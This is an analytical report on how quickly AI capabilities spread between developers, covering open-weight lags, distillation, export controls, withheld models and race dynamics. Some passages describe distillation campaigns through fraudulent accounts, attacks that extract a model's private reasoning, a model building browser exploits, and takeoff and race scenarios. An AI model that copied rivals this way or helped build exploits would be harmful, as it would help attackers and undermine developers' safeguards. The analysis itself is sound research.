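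A low score in this field may also be deliberate. Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits (attacks that use software flaws) before releasing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The gap for such a model partly reflects what its developer chose to release.

### Epoch AI's estimates since 2024

Epoch AI has estimated the gap between open-weight and closed models several times.

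| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Results on individual benchmarks | About a year |
| October 2025 | Index scores, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| 2026 | Index scores, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity scores only | 6–7 months |

A large part of the fall in open-weight models' estimated lag, from a year to three months, must come from the change of method rather than from progress in 2025. The Epoch AI estimate of three months includes 2023 and 2024, when the earlier method had put open models about a year behind. If the newer method had also found a one-year gap from January 2023 to October 2024, the average for the whole period would have been nearly eight months, even if the gap had vanished afterwards.

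The increase from three months to four is small, and the difference in index points rose only from about 7 to 8. The October 2026 figure covers a single field, so it isn't a continuation of the general estimates.

Other analyses disagree about when the gap was widest. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses Artificial Analysis's main index, puts the maximum at 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, and later gaps at about 2 to 3.5 months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. These findings are easier to reconcile because V3 and R1 came out less than four weeks apart, and one release can shorten the gap by months.

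The same analysis of 17 benchmarks separated public tests from private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Open models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten on the private ones. Epoch AI also cites evidence that open-weight models do worse on private tests, and suggests that their developers may tune them more aggressively to the public ones. If so, estimates based mostly on public tests make open models look more up to date than they are.

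### Gaps among the leading closed developers

The three leading American developers were much closer to one another in the autumn of 2026. On 23 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index with 58 points, according to Willison. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 55, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both had 53.

On 28 October, Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which only selected users could try, first, nine points above Argon. By 17 November, 20 days later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had passed Carbon to take first and second place. Google's Gemini 4 Neon came third the next day.

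Mantell and Stewart report that Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on Epoch AI's index, the same as Claude Fable 5.1. Going by Raschka's dates, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Google matched it in 29 days, counting to Argon's release to partners on 30 September, or 42 days, counting to its public release on 13 October.

These gaps are short partly because the developers release models so often. Google was well behind in early September, when its Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 157, but a single release then raised its score by nine points. That release must have been in development before Fable 5.1 came out. The companies were working in parallel, as drug companies did, so the gap of 29 days doesn't measure how long Google took to build an equivalent.

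The gap between open and closed models also widened quickly during these weeks. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro was only three points behind the leader on the Intelligence Index. By 4 December it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Kimi had come out between two rounds of releases, which made its position look unusually good.

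### When equal scores hide a difference

Two models can have nearly the same overall score but different strengths, because the score is an average. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 on Epoch AI's general index and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable in software engineering, 164 to 167.

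A larger difference appeared when Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. It judged the models by the standards it expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that ordinary benchmarks can mislead here because they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and because developers sometimes train their models for the test.

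In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% each. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested their successors. The two scored about the same on Epoch AI's index, but on the work tasks Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65%. None of the six models tested met the employee standard.

These results give different time gaps. OpenAI had caught up with Anthropic on the index by mid-November, but on the work tasks its new model only matched Fable 5.1, released about two and a half months earlier. The second result assumes the tasks and grading stayed comparable between October and November.

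The 17-point difference is limited evidence because the October test had only 11 tasks, with one attempt at each. Two perfect scores alone would add slightly more than 17 points to the average. The tasks also come from one small organisation with its own idea of good work.

Another test of professional work produced a different ranking. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, although it was weak in software engineering. Epoch AI's result therefore shows that developers tied on an index can be months apart on a particular kind of work, but not that Anthropic was ahead in professional work generally.

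### Models that the public can't use

Dates of public release are easy to find, but a developer may have had a model for some time before releasing it. If the "delay" is the time between finishing a model and releasing it, then

measured gap = true gap − leader's delay + follower's delay

Suppose one developer finishes a model in March and releases it in June, and a rival finishes an equally good one in September and releases it in October. The rival is six months behind, but the release dates are only four months apart. If both had waited equally long to release, the dates would also have been six months apart.

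A developer can show a model months before releasing it. Epoch AI's list gives OpenAI's o3 a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025, 117 days later. DeepSeek released R1 between those dates. Going by public releases, R1's competitor was o1, but OpenAI had already shown o3, which was stronger.

Claude Mythos Preview raises the same problem in cybersecurity. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws,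 about seven months ahead of trend, but a less clear practical gain in finding them.

A measure limited to public models leaves out Mythos Preview. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June, and Raschka measures the lag of Amazon's Ergo from that day. If Mythos Preview could already have reached the same score in April, Ergo was seven to eight months behind Anthropic when it came out, instead of a little under six. The true lag could be longer still, since Anthropic must have had Mythos Preview before announcing it.

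Leaving out Mythos Preview doesn't always matter so much. In April it scored 165 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, and GPT-5.5, which was publicly available, scored 162. GLM-5.3 scored 160, so its lag starts in April with either model.

It is harder to decide when a competitor has caught up. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, treat GLM-5.3, which arrived about five months after Mythos Preview, as a comparable open-weight model. But GLM-5.3 still had not matched Mythos Preview's score in October. Both descriptions can be right, because an attacker needs a model that can build a working exploit, and a higher score may add little for that purpose.

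Epoch AI's test supports the view that GLM-5.3 had reached that point. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the model studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and used them to build working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each. A government or company trying to protect its software will find it more useful to know how long a rival model takes to cross such a threshold than how long it takes to match a score.

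### Why these months don't extend the historical trend

Products from 1967–86 had an average entry lag of 3.4 years, or about 41 months. Kimi K3.1 Pro's three months is about a fourteenth of that, and Ergo's six months is about a seventh. Both are shorter than the ten months the historical trend would give if extended to 2026. However, the two AI figures measure a different event from the historical lags, so they should not be added to the end of that series.

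An entry lag ends when a competitor brings a product to market, even a much worse one, but a capability gap ends only when a follower's model matches the leader's on the chosen test. Closing a capability gap in three months is therefore more impressive than entering a market in three months. But the followers here were established developers, which already had the staff, data and customers that a new competitor would need to find.

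Reasoning models come closer to a new product in the historical sense. DeepSeek let the public try an early version of R1 on 20 November 2024, 69 days after o1-preview was released. If we treat reasoning models as a separate product and use the first-rival rule, the entry lag was a little over two months. But many people would call them an improved version of an existing product, and then they have no entry lag of their own.

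The capability gap also depends on how fast the leaders improve, which has no equivalent in the historical measure. Roughly,

gap in time = gap in points / points the leaders gain per month

A follower that stays 8 points behind the leaders on the index is eight months behind if the leaders gain one point a month, but four months behind if they gain two.

The best closed score among the models in Epoch AI's list rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 159 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or about 1.1 points a month. Bogaart and colleagues report that it had reached 174 by 11 November with Claude Fable 5.2, a gain of about 2.2 points a month. Some of that gain may come from revisions to the index, since GPT-6 Astra's own score rose from 166 to 169 between two of Epoch AI's publications. Even so, a follower could have seen its gap in months shrink considerably in 2026 without getting any closer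 in points.

A new product also has one entry lag under a given rule, while the time gap between two developers depends on the score used to measure it. The gap can't yet be measured for the highest scores, because no follower has reached them. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was 31 points below Claude Fable 5.2 on the Progress Index, so the time gap for Fable's score was still growing.

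## What speeds and slows the spread of AI capabilities between developers

Agarwal and Gort attributed shorter entry times mainly to knowledge moving more easily between firms, and partly to growing markets. In AI, knowledge reaches rivals through published research, staff who change employers, open-weight models and *distillation* (training one model on the outputs of another). The AI market is also growing fast, but competing in it is getting more expensive.

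### Published research

A published method saves a rival from repeating failed experiments. The rival's engineers read the paper, write their own version of the code, test it on a small model and, if it works, use it on a large one. A launch helps rivals even when the developer gives few details. After OpenAI released o1, every other developer knew that training a model to reason at length was worth the money.

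Leading developers now publish much less about their models. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) points out that OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Followers have disclosed some of what pioneers keep secret. In January 2025, DeepSeek published an account of how it had trained R1, which other developers could learn from.

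### Staff who change employers

Pilz and colleagues think more efficient training methods now spread mainly when employees switch companies. An engineer who moves may not take any code but will remember which ideas failed, so the new employer can skip those experiments.

California makes it easy for employees to join a rival because its law voids most non-compete agreements, which bar them from doing so after they leave a firm. Jovanovic and Wang argue that this may explain why Silicon Valley overtook the technology firms along Route 128 in Massachusetts, where courts enforced these agreements. In their model, banning the agreements discourages some innovators, who expect others to copy them, but also speeds up imitation. In a hypothetical case where 100 firms in each state could make a product, Massachusetts starts with 10 producers and California with 5. If the number of producers at first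 grows by about 20% a year in Massachusetts and about 40% in California, California takes the lead after about five years.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In 2025 Meta recruited researchers from several rivals, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. If this competitor's account is right, each bonus was about as much as GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. British courts can enforce non-competes, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had some staff in Britain on ones lasting up to a year. A year is several times longer than the current gaps between leading developers, so much of what a researcher knew would be out of date by the time they started a new job.

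### Open weights

A developer that downloads an open-weight model gets its abilities at once, without paying to train it. It can then train the model further on its own data or use it to teach another model. When DeepSeek released R1, for example, it also trained open-weight models from Meta and Alibaba on R1's answers and released the six resulting models for others to build on.

A model's weights don't include the training data or the skill needed to build a successor. A company that only adapts other developers' models therefore has to wait for their next release.

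### Distillation

To distil a rival's stronger model, a developer first needs access to it, often through many accounts. The developer sends large numbers of prompts about a skill it wants, such as programming, and collects the answers. It then trains its own model to reproduce them, or has the rival's model grade its own model's work.

DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 shows how well training a model on another model's answers can work. A mid-sized Alibaba model scored 47% on the AIME mathematics contest after DeepSeek trained it by trial and error, rewarding correct answers. The same base model scored about 73% when DeepSeek trained it on R1's answers instead.

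In that case DeepSeek copied its own model, but Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers of copying Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026).

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Using software tools, coding, computer vision |
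| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding, using software tools |

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours to start copying it. Historical competitors could not have started imitating a product such as the photocopier that quickly.

In September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies, describes distillation as the core of their development strategy, and says it significantly shortened their development times.

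The number of exchanges shows how much effort the companies made, but not how much their models improved. If an exchange yields 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on average, Anthropic's 16 million exchanges come to 16 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion, nearly a thousand times as many. Distillation on this scale can't supply a model's general knowledge, though the R1 experiment suggests it can add a lot of skill late in training. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it competes with these companies and supports export controls against China.

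American developers have since made distillation harder. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation, active since July 2026, to extract the private reasoning that the company's models produce before they answer. In OpenAI's internal tests, such attacks succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra but 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026).

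DeepSeek's researchers reportedly put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at three to six months, and thought it could grow to nine if they lost access to distillation completely (Parekh 2026, in *AI*, citing The Information). If they are right, distillation saves Chinese developers three to six months. This is the best available guess at how much time distillation saves, but it is rough because it relies on a second-hand report of an internal estimate.

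### A growing market with a rising price of entry

OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, put its annualised revenue at $2 billion in 2023 and more than $20 billion in 2025. Followers can win customers too. Parekh notes that Chinese models led usage in 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many developers' models. However, cheap models can be heavily used and still bring in little revenue.

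The growth of the market fits Agarwal and Gort's second cause, but the cost of entry has grown as well. Training GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million, or up to 22 times as much. A newcomer building the best model would have needed to earn up to 22 times as much to recover its investment in the same time. A large market therefore mainly attracts companies that can raise billions of dollars.

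### How better algorithms help both followers and leaders

A company that is content to match an older model faces a falling price. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a model to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz and colleagues combine the two reasons for this, cheaper chips and better algorithms, in one formula:

performance = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Here *i* is the money spent on computing power for training, *f*ₕ converts money into operations, and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance. As both functions improve, a given level of performance becomes cheaper. Pilz and colleagues call this the "access effect", and it helps followers reach old capabilities. A given budget also buys higher performance (the "performance effect"), which the biggest spenders use to reach new capabilities first.

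In an invented example, a leader can spend $640 million on a model, a second company $160 million and a small laboratory $10 million. Training becomes four times as efficient each year.

| Year | Cost of a model with capability X | Who can afford it | Leader's budget, relative to that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2,560 million | Nobody | 0.25 |
| 1 | $640 million | Leader | 1 |
| 2 | $160 million | Leader and second company | 4 |
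| 3 | $40 million | Leader and second company | 16 |
| 4 | $10 million | All three | 64 |

The second company gets X one year after the leader, and the small laboratory gets it three years after. By then the leader can afford a model that needs 64 times as much computing power as X, at the same efficiency. The general rule is

lag in years = ln(leader's budget / follower's budget) / ln(yearly gain in efficiency)

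Faster progress in algorithms shortens the lag if all developers share it. If the leader keeps secret a method that doubles its efficiency, the lag grows by half a year in this example. The lag also grows if the leader's budget rises faster than the follower's, as has often happened. Leaders lose their advantage if extra performance stops being useful, because followers can then reach the highest level that is still useful.

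Some algorithms help leading developers more than followers, even once published. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the made-up example of a design that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones four times as efficient. A follower that can afford only small runs would gain little from copying it.

If training efficiency improves fourfold each year, a follower with no other help would need to spend about 70% as much per model as the leader to stay three months behind. Chinese developers have trailed American ones by about that much, so either their training runs are not much smaller, or they benefit from distillation and the other channels.

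### Computing power and export controls

China has far less computing power than the United States. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres has the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a range from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest, has about 14 times as much. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Huawei site cost $6.4 billion and projects that it will have the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

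The difference in chip production is even larger. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia, mainly because export controls limit what Huawei can make.

It is harder to say how much this slows a follower. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also writes that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If an H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and training uses 40% of that, Horinger could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks, and Colossus 2 could do so in less than three days.

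A large Chinese developer therefore has enough computing power for such a run, but can do far fewer of them. Developers also need chips for experiments and for serving customers, and Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The largest models may also be out of reach. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that a claim about "most" Claude models doesn't rule out that Mythos and Fable used more than 10²⁶ operations.

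Until recently, Chinese developers could also rent American chips abroad. Parekh reports that Moonshot got most of its access to Nvidia chips this way, and that this access was vital for training Kimi K3. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau issued a rule to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around the controls (BIS, 2026). According to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), the rule requires licences for five more countries. Existing sites have until about mid-February 2027 to get a licence, so we can't judge how well the rule works from Chinese models released in 2026.

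Anthropic argues that followers' quick progress has made export controls look useless, even though much of that progress came from distilling American models. It also notes that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips.

### Secrecy and withheld models

A developer can use an unreleased model for its own research, while rivals can neither use nor distil it. Kaplan's post included results for three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, reports that the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model.

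Secrecy also limits what independent assessors can publish. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because, the company said, these details could help its rivals move faster.

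### Will the leads grow?

Competitors may keep following quickly because researchers will go on changing jobs, several companies are working on the same ideas at once, and many of them can carry out a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Those who expect leads to grow point out that distilling models and renting chips are getting harder, and that developers increasingly use their best models to help build the next ones.

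AI-run research is the least familiar of these forces. AP (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects progress to speed up further as AI takes over more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs don't get much larger.

Faster research doesn't automatically give a leader more time. Suppose two developers each gain one point a month on some index, and one is four months ahead. The leader then builds a model that doubles its research speed.

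| What the follower does | Gap in points | Gap in time |
|---|---|---|
| Builds an equivalent model four months later | 8 | 4 months |
| Gets access to the leader's model at once | 4 | 2 months |
| Builds an equivalent four months later, but gains only 1.5 points a month | 8 | 5.3 months |

In the first case the follower repeats the leader's path four months later. The leader is further ahead in ability, but the gap in time stays the same. Selling the model to everyone halves the gap. The lead grows in months only if the follower makes the same progress more slowly than the leader did, for instance because it has too few chips to run as many AI researchers. A shortage of computing power could therefore matter more in the future than it has so far.

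Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) looked at past technology races between states. The Soviet Union tested a fission bomb 49 months after the United States. The United States launched its first satellite four months after Sputnik, and sent its first astronaut into space less than a month after Yuri Gagarin's flight. Bostrom concluded that the leader in such races is typically a few months to a few years ahead. Whether that lead would let one project go through the "takeoff" alone depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Only one project is likely to be in the takeoff if it lasts days, several almost certainly will be if it lasts decades, and either could happen if it lasts months or a few years.

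Critics have disputed the fast takeoff more than the lags. In a 2014 review of the book's argument, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that one project could outgrow the rest of the world, because progress usually comes from many small innovations at many firms. Paul Christiano argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that slightly weaker systems would come before any system able to improve itself dramatically, so rivals would be close behind.

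The comparison with states also has problems. It covers only technologies that at least two states badly wanted, which favours short lags. Soviet spies in the American bomb project shortened the lag for nuclear weapons. The satellite lag ends when the second state launches a satellite, even one much worse than the first, so these lags resemble entry lags more than capability gaps. Even so, Bostrom's range includes the gaps seen in AI so far. A developer with a three-month lead would go through a takeoff alone only if the takeoff were very fast.

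### How long defenders have

Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to appear first at the companies that spend most on computing power, and then to spread. Defenders can use the time in between. If a follower arrives five months after the leader, and the leader takes one month to discover what its model can do and two more to get it to the people who maintain important software, those maintainers have two months to fix its flaws. Developers can lengthen that period by testing models early and giving defenders access before the public.

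Leaders can also use newer models to defend against attackers who have older ones. This is more promising in cybersecurity, where defenders can repair a flaw for good, than in biology. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker one designed.

Governments may want to slow the spread itself. Jovanovic and Wang find that restricting the spread of ideas makes society worse off, but their model covers only output and prices, not the harm a dangerous technology could do. Restrictions are also hard to enforce if the necessary training runs are small. backslashN worries that this undermines proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. By the earlier arithmetic, a cluster a tenth the size of Horinger could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a year. According to IT之家, Anthropic has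 recommended since June that rules for large developers apply from 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold it previously supported.

### Short leads and the willingness to pause

A developer that is three months ahead may lose its lead if it stops for four months. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a simple model of this pressure. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding a disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, and the team with the highest value of ability minus safety wins. If the teams know one another's abilities and consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, the leader can set its safety level no higher than its lead. A lead of 0.3 therefore gives a 30% chance of avoiding disaster.

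Real developers probably don't see a rival's success as a disaster, so they would be more careful than the model predicts. A leader that pauses may also lose less of its advantage than the size of its lead suggests. If followers depend on distilling the leader's newest models, they will slow down when it stops releasing them.

Developers can avoid some of the pressure by slowing down together. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that they adopt common limits, based partly on how well their models predict text, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan offered to work on shared measures, and *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Anthropic, refers to a similar call for coordination by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In Armstrong and colleagues'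 model, better information about rivals makes a race more dangerous, so publishing such measurements without agreeing on limits could increase the danger. Any agreement would also have to last while followers, some of which may not have signed it, were a few months behind.

### Why fast copying need not bring transformative AI sooner

Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Its arrival date depends on the leading developer. If one developer builds it in 2035, it arrives in 2035 whether rivals follow three months or three years later. A short gap between developers is weak evidence of how much work the leader has left.

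Copying could still indirectly bring that date forward or push it back. Competition may push the leader to spend more and release sooner, and when ideas spread widely, more people can improve on them. But a short lead gives a company less reason to spend billions on an AI model. In Jovanovic and Wang's economic model, faster imitation encourages innovation only if lower prices bring in many more customers and imitators pay the innovator enough for the idea. A rival that distils an AI model through fraudulent accounts pays its developer at most the price of using it.

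Rival developers can lower prices and offer more choice, but wide use also depends on the work users must do to adopt AI. A hospital that wants to use AI for diagnosis still has to test it, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes, even if a second company offers an equally good model.
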